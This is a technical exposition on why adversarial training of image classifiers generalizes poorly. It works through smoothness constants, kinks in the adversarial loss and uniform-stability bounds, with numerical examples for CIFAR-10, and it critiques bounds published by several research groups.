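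The size of the smoothness constants may matter more than whether they are finite. The softplus function ln(1 + e^(βu))/β is smooth, never differs from ReLU by more than ln 2/β, and has a slope that changes at a rate of up to β/4. At β = 100, the difference is at most 0.007 and the slope changes at a rate of up to 25. At β = 10,000, the two functions are practically identical, but the slope can change at a rate of 2,500, and the third derivative, which enters H_z, is 10,000 times as large as at β = 100. A network of such units satisfies the assumptions but would behave just like a ReLU network. Experiments that swap activation functions are of interest because the size of the constants matters.

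Some activation functions satisfy the assumption behind L_z but not the one behind H_z. Liu and colleagues list ELU among the functions smooth enough for L_z. In its standard form, ELU equals u for positive u and e^u − 1 otherwise. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0 at u = 0, so a network of ELUs has no finite H_z.

### Global and local constants

Smooth units don't guarantee a single L_z that works for all weights either. In logistic regression, the bound on L_z contains ‖w‖, and the gradient for an image x at right angles to w does change at a rate of about ‖x‖‖w‖/4 when the weights are large.

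In deeper networks the same problem affects L_θ, because each layer's weights multiply the effect of the others. *The duality structure gradient descent algorithm* (2017) assumes bounded inputs and activation functions with bounded derivatives, but still bounds the second derivative only for one layer's weights at a time. *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (2025) restricts all parameters to between −C and C, and its constants depend on C. For inputs between 0 and 1, the values entering the first layer's units are at most C plus C times the number of inputs. With C = 1, this bound is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image, and later layers can multiply it further.

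A finite training run stays within a bounded region because each SGD step has length at most αL. Every run of a smooth network therefore has a finite L_z, though it may be larger for longer runs.

A smoothness constant that covers the whole region can still be far larger than any rate of gradient change that occurs during training. Suppose ‖x‖‖w‖ = 100 in logistic regression. The bound that holds at every margin is 1 + 25 = 26. For an image that the classifier gets right with a margin of 5, σ(−m) is 0.0067 and σ′(m) is about the same, so the gradient changes at a rate of at most 0.67, which is almost 40 times smaller than the global bound.

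The local rate also depends on the budget. If an attack lowers the margin of that image from 5 to 0, the bound on the rate at the attacked image rises from 0.67 to 25.5. More generally, a larger budget adds images to the set an attack can reach, so the largest rate over that set cannot fall. The product εL_z can then grow faster than ε even if the weights stay the same.

The weights also change with the budget. Liu and colleagues measured the curvature of the adversarial loss in the parameters for CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets, using the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. The curvature at the end of training rose consistently with the budget. This curvature is a local counterpart of L_θ, not L_z, but the result is a reason not to treat any of the constants as fixed while ε varies.

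### What current methods can estimate

Even the better-known constant, the Lipschitz constant of a network's output with respect to its input, is hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended this result to all L_p norms and showed that even approximating the constant is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers.

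Useful estimates are possible despite the worst-case hardness, and Luo and colleagues review the main ones. The method that needs the least computation multiplies together each layer's largest stretch factor. This gives a valid but often very loose upper bound, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layer outputs. If those directions were independent and random, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each layer after the first, or roughly 30,000 for ten layers. Real layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

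Sampling gradients around an image and extrapolating to their maximum often comes closer to the true local constant but gives no guarantee. LipSDP turns the problem into a convex optimization and gives tight certified bounds, but it needs much more computation. LipMIP uses integer programming to compute the exact constant for ReLU networks on a bounded set of inputs, which takes even more computation.

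Recent work has focused on making the certified methods faster. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the optimization problem in LipSDP grows with the depth of the network. ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, usually gives looser ones. Abuduweili and Liu go furthest toward speed with a formula that needs only the depth, the widths and the variance of the weights. The formula assumes the weights are random, which is true before training but may not be afterwards.

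All of these methods estimate how the output changes with the input, but L_z requires the mixed derivative, which describes how the gradient in the parameters changes with the input. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a direct measurement of a similar quantity, using a network's outputs instead of its loss. The network had only 12,800 parameters, 40 inputs and ten outputs, yet the measurement took more than half a billion gradient evaluations over its 4,000 training examples. The resulting norm was 4.685. Because this was a ReLU network, the derivative describes only the smooth regions between kinks and misses the jumps in the parameter gradient at the kinks.

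For each image, the mixed derivative of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is a matrix with about 11 million rows and 3,072 columns. Power iteration, which Luo and colleagues describe for single layers, can find its largest stretch factor without writing out the whole matrix. It only requires repeated multiplication by the matrix and its transpose, and automatic differentiation can supply both products with roughly as much computation as a few gradients. A cruder check is to attack an image, compute the training gradient before and after, and divide the size of the difference by the distance the image moved.

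Either procedure gives a lower bound on L_z, whereas a theorem needs an upper bound. The lower bound may be more useful for testing the explanation, because it reflects the images and parameters that occur during training. By measuring it at every budget in a sweep, one could check whether εL_z increases along with the gap.

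## Why the adversarial loss is only approximately smooth

The stability-based explanation assumes that the gradient of the ordinary loss l changes gradually with the parameters. But adversarial training minimizes the adversarial loss h, which can have kinks where its gradient jumps, even if l has none. These jumps are at most 2εL_z, which is how the product of ε and L_z enters the theory.

### How a maximum creates kinks

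Suppose an attack could choose between only two altered copies of an image, A and B. As the parameters move along a line, the loss on each copy traces a smooth curve, and h follows whichever curve is higher. Where the curves cross, the worst copy switches from A to B, and the slope of h changes abruptly from one curve's slope to the other's. h itself does not jump, because both copies have the same loss at the crossing.

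A real perturbation budget allows infinitely many perturbed copies of an input, so the worst copy may also drift gradually as the parameters change. Liu and colleagues locate the kinks at parameters where an arbitrarily small change can move the worst copy by more than a fixed distance. Such jumps may be common in practice, since Mądry and colleagues found many nearly tied perturbations, and a small update could easily change which one is the worst.

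Away from the kinks, Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of h. If l is continuously differentiable in θ and a single input z* within the budget has the highest loss, then:

∇h(θ, z) = ∇l(θ, z*)

One can therefore treat z* as fixed when differentiating, even though it depends on θ, because small changes in z* have no first-order effect on the loss. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (2021) includes the condition that the maximizer is unique. When several inputs tie for the maximum, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for losses that are convex in the parameters. At a kink, the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied inputs replaces the gradient, and its members are called subgradients.

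### Proof of the lemma

Liu and colleagues proved the following lemma, which Xiao and colleagues made the basis of their stability analysis. For any two parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂ and any example z:

|h(θ₁, z) − h(θ₂, z)| ≤ L ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇h(θ₁, z) − ∇h(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_z

Let z₁ be the worst input for θ₁ and z₂ the worst input for θ₂. For the first inequality, suppose that h is larger at θ₁. Since z₂ is the worst input for θ₂, l(θ₂, z₂) is at least l(θ₂, z₁). It follows that:

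h(θ₁, z) − h(θ₂, z) = l(θ₁, z₁) − l(θ₂, z₂) ≤ l(θ₁, z₁) − l(θ₂, z₁) ≤ L ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

If h is larger at θ₂, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. The second inequality takes four steps.

1. By Danskin's theorem, the difference between the gradients of h is ∇l(θ₁, z₁) − ∇l(θ₂, z₂).
2. Subtract and add ∇l(θ₂, z₁), which splits this into [∇l(θ₁, z₁) − ∇l(θ₂, z₁)] + [∇l(θ₂, z₁) − ∇l(θ₂, z₂)].
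3. The first bracket compares two parameter vectors on the same input, so its norm is at most L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The second compares two inputs under the same parameters, so its norm is at most L_z‖z₁ − z₂‖_p.
4. Both z₁ and z₂ lie within ε of z, so they are at most 2ε apart.

If several inputs tie, the bound holds for every pair of tied gradients and therefore also for their weighted averages.

Xiao and colleagues call a function η-approximately smooth if its gradient satisfies an inequality of this form with a fixed additive term η, so h has η = 2εL_z. When η = 0, this is ordinary smoothness. Every function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the definition with η = 2L, so the lemma is only informative if εL_z is smaller than L. Approximate smoothness improves stability bounds, but Xiao and colleagues note that optimization research has rarely used it because it does not improve the convergence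 rate over that for general non-smooth functions.

Steps 2 to 4 do not require z₁ and z₂ to be the worst inputs, so the inequality also covers the gradients that SGD computes at PGD's approximate maxima, although these are not exactly gradients of h. The drawback is that the allowance does not depend on how the attack chooses its perturbations.

Wang and colleagues require altered images to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, which can lower the allowance. In a purely black and white image, each pixel can then move in only one direction, so two altered copies differ by at most ε in the L-infinity norm and the allowance halves to εL_z. This is relevant to MNIST, but halving an upper bound is not enough to explain why the gap there is so small.

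### A kink in logistic regression

With a single weight and a single pixel, the adversarial loss of logistic regression is h(w) = ln(1 + e^(−ywx + ε|w|)). Its slope for w ≠ 0 is:

h′(w) = σ(−ywx + ε|w|) · (−yx + ε sign(w))

As w approaches zero, the first factor approaches 1/2, so the slope is (−yx − ε)/2 just to the left of zero and (−yx + ε)/2 just to the right, a jump of exactly ε. The worst input switches from x + yε to x − yε, a distance of 2ε. At w = 0, the local L_z is 1/2, so the allowance is 2ε × 1/2 = ε. This equals the jump, so the lemma is tight here.

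Liu and colleagues plot this kink for x = 1 and y = −1 at budgets of 0.6 and 1.2. The slopes at w = 0 are as follows.

| Budget | Slope just left of zero | Slope just right of zero | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

At a budget of 0.6, h increases with w on both sides of the kink, so training moves w to negative values, which classify the example correctly. At 1.2, the attacker can change the sign of x, and h is lowest at the kink, where w is zero and both classes get a probability of 1/2. Liu and colleagues prove that setting all weights to zero also minimizes the adversarial loss of linear classifiers with three or more classes, once the budget is large enough.

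With a budget of 1.2, a step against the gradient at a worst input can also raise h. When w = 0, all inputs have the same loss, so the attack may return x + ε = 2.2. The gradient there is 1.1, and a step against it moves w to the left, where h is higher. The descent guarantee that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem therefore also requires the maximizer to be unique. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a more general objection from Latorre and colleagues: a step that lowers the loss on one adversarial example can raise it on others. Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients at several adversarial examples. Here, the gradients at 2.2 and −0.2 are 1.1 and −0.1, and weights of 1/12 and 11/12 give an average of zero, as there should be at a minimum.

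Kinks also make it harder for SGD to settle. At a budget of 1.2, the slope stays at about 1.1 on one side of the minimum and −0.1 on the other, however close w gets, so SGD with a fixed step size keeps crossing the minimum. Liu and colleagues prove a general bound for a constant step size of 1/(L_θ√T). After enough steps, the probability that the gradient is larger than γεL_z is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for any γ of at least 2. The bound is 1 at γ = 2, where it is uninformative, and one third at γ = 4. This result is consistent with larger gradients persisting at larger budgets but does not prove that they will.

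### Many pixels

With d pixels and an L-infinity budget, the worst input is x − yε sign(w), with the sign taken of each weight separately. If w passes through zero and every weight changes from negative to positive, each entry of the gradient jumps by ε, so the whole gradient jumps by ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this is about 1.74, compared with 0.03 for a single pixel. The lemma is tight here too, since the local L_z in the L-infinity norm is √d/2 at w = 0.

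Most kinks are far smaller than the worst case. When only one weight changes sign, the attack reverses its change to one colour value, and the gradient jumps by 2εs, where s is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label on the attacked image. At s = 1/2 the jump is ε, about 1/55 of the worst case for CIFAR-10. If the classifier gets the attacked image right with a margin of 5, s is 0.0067 and the jump is about 0.0004. Yet the old and new perturbations are 2ε apart in the L-infinity norm in every case, so the lemma's allowance is the same whether the attack reverses one colour value or all 3,072.

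### The parallel claim for the Hessian

Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for second derivatives:

‖∇²h(θ₁, z) − ∇²h(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ H_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εH_z

They call such a function ν-approximately ρ-Hessian Lipschitz. In their definition, ν multiplies the parameter distance and ρ is the allowance, but in their lemma the roles are reversed. Their later proofs use the lemma's convention, so this appears to be a harmless slip in the definition.

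The proof has a more serious problem. It replaces the Hessian of h with the Hessian of l at the worst input and then repeats the steps of the gradient proof. But Danskin's theorem covers only first derivatives. Differentiating ∇h(θ, z) = ∇l(θ, z*) once more, while letting z* depend on θ, gives:

∇²h = ∇²l(θ, z*) + M · dz*/dθ

Here M is the mixed derivative of l with respect to the parameters and the input. Moving z* has no first-order effect on the loss, but it can change the gradient to first order.

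The extra term is zero whenever a small change in θ leaves the worst input z* unchanged. Under an L-infinity budget, this happens if the loss has a non-zero slope in every pixel at z*. Each pixel is then at one end of its allowed range, so z* is a corner of the box of allowed images and stays there when θ changes slightly. In logistic regression, z* stays at the same corner until a weight changes sign. But if the loss has zero slope in some pixel, the worst value for that pixel may lie inside its range and move with θ.

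### When the worst input moves

Under an L2 budget, the allowed images form a ball, which has no corners. For logistic regression, the worst input is x* = x − yεw/‖w‖, so it moves whenever w changes direction. The exact Hessian is:

∇²h = s(1 − s) x*x*ᵀ + (sε/‖w‖)(I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²)

The first term is the Hessian of l at x*. The second term, which is missing from the proof by Wang and colleagues, adds curvature in every direction perpendicular to w and grows without bound as w approaches zero.

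Their inequality fails, for example, for an image of length 1, an L2 budget of 0.1, and two weight vectors of lengths 0.01 and 0.02 that point the same way. Since s is close to 1/2, the missing term is about 5 for the shorter vector and 2.5 for the longer one, so the Hessians differ by about 2.5. With the constants for logistic regression, the right-hand side of the inequality is only about 0.11. Wang and colleagues state their result for both L2 and L-infinity budgets, so it is false as stated, even for a smooth loss.

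Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derive a similar term for networks in general. They assume that the loss is nearly linear in the image within the budget. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, an L2 attack then raises the loss by ε‖g‖. Differentiating twice with respect to the parameters gives:

∇²h ≈ ∇²l(θ, z) + (ε/‖g‖) GᵀG + remainder

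where G describes how g changes with the parameters. Xu and Zhang treat the remainder as negligible. But it includes a third-derivative term, which is the first-order change in ∇²l as the image moves from z to z*, the change that H_z bounds. Their approximation therefore keeps the kind of term that Wang and colleagues leave out and drops the one that they keep. Which of the two matters more will depend on the network, since the GᵀG term is divided by ‖g‖ and so becomes more important as the loss becomes less sensitive to the image.

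For L-infinity budgets, Xu and Zhang find that only pixels whose entry in g is exactly zero contribute to the extra term, so the term vanishes as long as the signs of g are stable. At a zero entry the sign can jump from −1 to 1, which produces a kink in h that the finite curvature in their formula does not fully capture. Their main experiments use an L-infinity budget, so this also weakens their use of the term to explain why adversarially trained networks have such high curvature.

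Following Liu and colleagues, Xu and Zhang hold the worst perturbation fixed as the parameters change when they measure curvature. This gives the Hessian of l at the attacked images and omits the extra term. If the attack finds the true maximum, the result may underestimate the curvature of h but cannot overestimate it. The loss on a fixed attacked image never exceeds h and equals it at the current parameters, so h must curve upwards at least as much.

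### Kinks and the integral of the Hessian

Even under an L-infinity budget, the Hessian does not capture all of the change in the gradient of h. In their proof for non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues calculate that change by integrating the Hessian along the straight line between two parameter vectors. This is valid if h is twice differentiable along the line, as their definition requires, but if the line crosses a kink, the integral misses the jump in the gradient there.

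In the one-pixel example with a budget of 0.6, the slope of h rises from about 0.200 at w = −0.01 to 0.806 at w = 0.01. The second derivative is about 0.04 to the left of zero and 0.64 to the right, so integrating it gives only 0.007 of the 0.607 rise. Adding the jump in slope at zero would account for the rest, but the size of that jump depends on L_z, not H_z.

### Strongly concave inner problems

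The allowance disappears if the worst input is unique and moves gradually. A sufficient condition is that l is strongly concave in the input, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some μ > 0 in every direction. The loss at the maximum then exceeds the loss at any other allowed input by at least μ/2 times the squared distance between them. Let D be the distance between z₁ and z₂. Applying this to both parameter vectors and adding the results gives:

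μD² ≤ [l(θ₁, z₁) − l(θ₁, z₂)] − [l(θ₂, z₁) − l(θ₂, z₂)]

The right-hand side is the amount by which the difference in loss between z₁ and z₂ changes as the parameters move from θ₂ to θ₁. The gradient of that difference has norm at most L_zD, so the right-hand side is at most L_zD‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Dividing by μD gives D ≤ (L_z/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Using this in step 4 of the lemma's proof instead of D ≤ 2ε gives:

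‖∇h(θ₁, z) − ∇h(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ (L_θ + L_z²/μ) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

So h is smooth in the ordinary sense, and the budget no longer appears in the bound.

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain strong concavity by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty. Their attack maximizes l(θ, z′) − γc(z′, z), where c measures the size of the change from z to z′. If γ exceeds the maximum rate at which the loss's gradient with respect to the image changes as the image changes, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature of the loss. In the one-pixel example with a penalty of γ/2 times the squared change, the best change near w = 0 is about w/(2γ), so it passes gradually through zero as w changes sign, whereas under a fixed budget it jumps from −ε to ε.

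Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) analysed the stability of training under the same kind of assumption. Xiao and colleagues object that the loss is not strongly concave in the image in practice. They also object that the resulting bound is the same as for ordinary training, which does not fit the poor generalization of adversarially trained networks. Logistic regression supports the first objection because its loss is convex in the image. When the weight w is nonzero, the worst input therefore lies on the edge of the perturbation budget, and it can switch to the opposite edge when w changes sign.

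## How a small budget enters the bound on the gap

Xiao and colleagues use the approximate smoothness of h to bound the robust generalization gap in loss. One term in their bound multiplies the budget ε by L_z and by the sum of all the step sizes in training. The rest of the bound shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, but this term does not, so it can dominate even when ε is small.

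### Stability and the expected gap

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes its output only a little. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied a strict version of this idea, uniform stability, to SGD. Let A(S) be the parameters that training produces from a dataset S. Training is uniformly stable with level u if the following holds for every example z and every pair of datasets S and S′ that differ in one example:

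E[h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z)] ≤ u

The expectation E averages over the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples.

The expected gap is then at most u. To see why, take a training example z_i and a fresh example z_i′ from the same distribution, and let S^i be the dataset with z_i′ in place of z_i. The network A(S^i) trained on z_i′ just as A(S) trained on z_i, so on average their losses on those examples are equal. One can therefore write the expected gap as an average over i:

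expected gap = average of E[h(A(S), z_i′) − h(A(S^i), z_i′)]

Both terms measure the loss on the same example, which was used to train A(S^i) but not A(S). Since S and S^i differ in only one example, each difference in loss is at most u.

The definition covers every pair of datasets, so it doesn't depend on the data distribution, as Wang and colleagues point out. The level u must allow for a very strange training set with a very strange replacement, even if neither would occur in practice.

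### Following two training runs

Suppose two runs start from the same parameters and pick examples in the same order, one from S and the other from S′. Let δ be the distance between their parameters. Since h has Lipschitz constant L, their losses on any example differ by at most Lδ, so it is enough to bound δ at the end of training.

At most steps, both runs pick the same example z. Their parameters θ₁ and θ₂ may differ, however, so the attack may return different inputs z₁ and z₂. After the step, the difference between the two parameter vectors is:

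[θ₁ − α∇l(θ₁, z₁)] − [θ₂ − α∇l(θ₂, z₁)] + α[∇l(θ₂, z₂) − ∇l(θ₂, z₁)]

The first two brackets describe ordinary SGD steps on the same input z₁. Hardt and colleagues show that such steps cannot move the runs further apart if l is convex in the parameters and α is at most 2/L_θ. The last bracket compares two inputs that are at most 2ε apart, so it adds at most 2αεL_z, or αη.

With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example on which the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most αL, so δ grows by at most 2αL. On average, one step therefore increases δ by at most α(η + 2L/n). Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives the bound of Xiao and colleagues:

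expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) Σα, with η = 2εL_z

Here Σα is the sum of the step sizes. At ε = 0 the bound becomes 2L²Σα/n, which Hardt and colleagues proved for ordinary training.

Xiao and colleagues prove the result with a longer argument that covers every convex, approximately smooth function. For inexact attacks, they replace ε with ε plus the attack's error, and they infer that weak attacks lead to worse generalization. But the original bound already covers inexact attacks through the allowance η, and it gives no reason to expect a larger gap from weaker attacks.

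The budget matters here only because the attacked input depends on the parameters. If training used random noise instead, both runs could add the same noise to a shared image, and the term αη would disappear. This fits the results of *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models in which methods designed for robustness to random perturbations had smaller generalization errors than adversarial training. But randomly perturbed images are also easier to classify than attacked ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability.

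The budget term also disappears if the loss is strongly concave in the input. In *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) make that assumption for training against several types of attack at once. Their bound for a constant step size is 2L²αT/n, the same as for ordinary training.

### The bound at 2/255

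Suppose that L = L_z = 1, the training set is the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the budget is 2/255. Then the budget term η is 4/255, or about 0.0157, which is about 390 times the ordinary term 2L/n, 0.00004.

The differing example can push the runs apart about 127 times as far in one step as a shared example can. But the runs sample it only once in 50,000 steps on average and use shared examples the rest of the time. More data makes the differing example rarer, but shared examples can still push the runs apart, so the budget term does not shrink. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training with SGD as not uniformly stable.

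The ratio of 390 depends on the assumed constants. In general it is εnL_z/L, and L_z and L are unknown for networks like ResNet-18.

### Too loose to predict a gap

Now suppose that training lasts 200 epochs with batches of 128 images and a constant step size of 0.01. One epoch takes 391 steps, so T is about 78,200 and the step sizes sum to 782. (Batches do not change the bound. The differing example turns up 128 times as often, but with 1/128 of the weight.) The bound on the gap is then:

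(0.0157 + 0.00004) × 782 ≈ 12

A classifier that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A loss of 12 means the correct label gets a probability of about six in a million. The bound passes 2.3 after 37 epochs, and at a budget of 8/255 it ends at 49, so practically any gap measured in an experiment would satisfy it.

The stepped schedule that Xiao and colleagues also used makes the bound even looser. Its step sizes sum to about 4,125, which gives a bound of 65 at a budget of 2/255.

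Under this schedule, about 95 percent of the sum comes from the first 100 epochs, before the first cut in the learning rate. The bound grows ten times more slowly after the cut, yet this is when Rice and colleagues saw robust test error start to rise. The theory therefore does not explain why overfitting starts when it does. Their observation does not contradict the bound, because an upper bound can hold without following the actual gap.

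### Early stopping

For the whole excess risk, one also needs a bound on E_opt. Xiao and colleagues take a standard one for convex losses, in which d₀ is the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones. With a constant step size:

E_gen + E_opt ≤ L(η + 2L/n)αT + d₀²/(αT) + L²α

Longer training increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best stopping time:

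T* = d₀ / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n))

With the constants used above and d₀ = 10, the formula gives these stopping times:

| Budget | Best number of steps | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158,000 | 404 |
| 2/255 | 7,970 | 20 |
| 8/255 | 3,990 | 10 |

The epoch counts depend on the invented value of d₀, but their ratios do not, provided d₀ is the same at every budget. Adversarial training at 2/255 should stop after about a twentieth as many epochs as ordinary training, and quadrupling the budget should halve that number. These stopping times are best for the bound but may not be best for the network. The bound on E_opt also applies to some step during training rather than to the last one. Since T* is unknown in practice, Xiao and colleagues suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop.

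They interpret a cyclic learning rate in the same way. If the step size rises steadily from zero to 2α and then falls back to zero, its sum is the same as for a constant step size α, so the bound doesn't change. The schedule helps only if it lets training finish in fewer steps.

### Weight averaging

Some practitioners use the average of the parameters over training instead of the final parameters. The distance between the averages of two runs is at most the average distance between the runs. With a constant step size, the bound on the distance between the runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its average over training is half its final value. Averaging therefore halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on E_opt unchanged. Hardt and colleagues had already obtained the same halving for ordinary training.

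Xiao and colleagues also state this result for varying step sizes, but the last line of their proof requires a constant step size. When the step size falls during training, the large early steps affect most of the averaged parameters. For the stepped schedule, averaging over all 200 epochs lowers the bound by only about 27 percent. Averaging over the last 50 epochs would leave it almost unchanged because the step sizes are very small by then.

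### More and less convexity

A strongly convex loss curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Each step on a shared example then multiplies δ by at most 1 − αμ before adding αη, so old differences fade. The resulting bound no longer depends on T:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn)

Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear in this case, although adversarial training would still generalize worse than ordinary training. A penalty on the squared weights makes a convex loss strongly convex. But their experiments used a penalty coefficient of 0.0005. With the constants above, that gives a limit of about 31, which is higher than the bound of 12 for a 200-epoch run.

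Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which even an ordinary step on a shared example can multiply δ by up to 1 + αL_θ. With a constant step size, these factors compound exponentially. Xiao and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink, so that step t has size at most 1/(L_θt). If the loss never exceeds B, they obtain:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ (BL_θ + (2L² + Lηn)T) / (L_θ(n − 1))

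With L_θ = 1 and the other constants as before, this is about 1,230 after 78,200 steps. A more careful version in their appendix does much better. It uses an observation by Hardt and colleagues that the two runs stay identical until they meet the differing example. The probability of meeting it in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and if that happens, the losses can differ by at most B. Otherwise, the runs start to separate only after step t₀, when the steps are already small. Choosing the best t₀ gives approximately:

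expected robust generalization gap ≤ (2/(n − 1)) √(B(2L² + Lηn)T/L_θ)

For B = 10 this is about 1. It grows roughly with √ε, so raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 doubles it, whereas the budget term in the convex bound quadruples.

The bound of 1 depends on a step-size schedule that hardly anyone would use. The step sizes sum to about 12 instead of 782, and the step size has fallen to 0.0026 by the end of the first epoch. With the same steps, the bound for a convex loss would be only 0.19. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the non-convex version of the stability bound much weaker. Xiao and colleagues see no major difference between the two cases, which is fair only in that η appears in both.

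Zhang and colleagues apply the non-convex theorem to networks with a cross-entropy loss. They make their assumptions about the network's outputs instead of the loss, so both constants in their allowance, 4εL_z + 2L, refer to the outputs. The allowance is still 2L at zero budget, so their bound does not reduce to the one for ordinary training. With both constants equal to 1, going from 2/255 to 8/255 raises the allowance by less than 5 percent, so a bound of this form does little to explain why the gap grows with ε. The 2L term seems avoidable, since they also assume that the outputs change gradually with the input.

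### The lower bound

Xiao and colleagues also show that the distance between the two runs can be at least of order ηα√T. They adapt a construction from *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020). On every training example but one, the loss is η times the amount by which the largest parameter exceeds a tiny threshold, or zero if none exceeds it. A gradient step on the remaining example raises every parameter slightly.

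In a run without that example, all the parameters start at zero and stay there. In the other run, the parameters creep past the threshold. SGD then pushes the largest one down by αη, which makes a different parameter the largest, and the next step pushes that one down. Each push is at right angles to the earlier ones, so by Pythagoras' theorem T pushes add up to a distance of about αη√T. The construction needs at least T parameters, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million, more than enough for the 78,200 steps above.

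Xiao and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT. The theorems prove less than this, because the lower bound shows only that a function with this behaviour exists, and it concerns the distance between parameters. In the example, both runs end with almost no loss on the shared examples even though their parameters are far apart. The gap in a real network could therefore grow more slowly than √T, or not grow at all.

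### A bound without the budget

In the earlier paper *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng treated the adversarial loss as an arbitrary non-smooth convex function and applied the upper bound of Bassily and colleagues, which does not contain ε.

That bound follows the squared distance δ². For a convex loss, the difference between the gradients of the two runs never points against the difference between their parameters. A step on a shared example can therefore push the runs sideways or past each other, but never directly apart. Since each gradient has length at most L, such a step adds at most 4α²L² to δ². With the constants from the proof, this leads to:

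expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(2Lα√T + 4LαT/n)

Xiao and colleagues object that this bound is the same for a budget near zero as for one of 16/255, although the gaps are very different. The objection is reasonable, but this bound is often tighter than theirs. In the 200-epoch example it is 5.7 at every budget, and theirs is lower only for budgets below about 0.9/255. Both bounds are valid for exact attacks on a convex loss, so one can always use the smaller. The smaller bound is constant from 2/255 to 10/255, the range of the experiments, so together the two published bounds predict no growth with ε there.

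Xing and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order α√T on the instability for an actual adversarial loss, built from a smooth convex l, and they attribute this instability to the kinks. Taking n² steps of size n^(−3/2) would keep both the training error and the instability small, but for CIFAR-10 this would mean 2.5 billion steps of about 0.00000009 each, which they call impractical. They propose adding a little random noise to the parameters and images before each attack, so that training rarely lands near a kink, and they prove that this improves stability for linear and logistic regression.

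### Combining the two approaches

Following the squared distance also improves the bound of Xiao and colleagues. Let g be the length of the difference between the two gradients on a shared example. One of their lemmas implies that if g exceeds η, convexity pulls the runs together strongly enough to reduce δ² by at least 2α²(g − η)², provided that α is at most 1/L_θ. The step also adds α²g². The net increase is at most:

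α²(g² − 2(g − η)²) ≤ 2α²η²

If g is at most η, the increase is at most α²η². So a shared example never adds more than 2α²η² to δ². Summing over the run and including the differing example gives:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(√2 ηα√T + 2LαT/n)

This bound still grows with the budget, and at ε = 0 it reduces to the result for ordinary training. It also has the same √T as the lower bound, so √T is the right order for the distance between the runs when the attacks are exact and the losses are convex. The table compares the three bounds for the 200-epoch example.

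| Bound | ε = 0 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 0.03 | 12 | 49 |
| Bassily and colleagues | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Combined | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

In the combined bound, the budget term at 2/255 is only about twice the ordinary term. Most of the factor of 390 therefore comes from adding up the pushes as if they all pointed in the same direction.

The combined figures are too small for real networks. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly and misclassifies half of the attacked test images must therefore have a gap of about 0.35 or more, which is above the 0.28 in the table. So either L and L_z are larger than 1 in practice or the lack of convexity matters, and probably both are true.

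The combined bound also requires an attack that finds the exact maximum. Suppose the loss is l = wx with one weight, the image is x = 0, and the attack returns the input with the lowest loss instead of the highest. SGD then moves w away from zero on both sides, so two runs that start on opposite sides separate by 2αε at every step, which is exactly αη, and the distance between them grows in proportion to T. PGD is far better than this attack, but it is not exact. Xing and colleagues allow for inexact attacks with an extra term proportional to the product of L_z, the attack's error and the sum of the step sizes. In the 200-epoch example, missing the worst input by 1/255 could add about 6 to the bound.

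### Recent extensions

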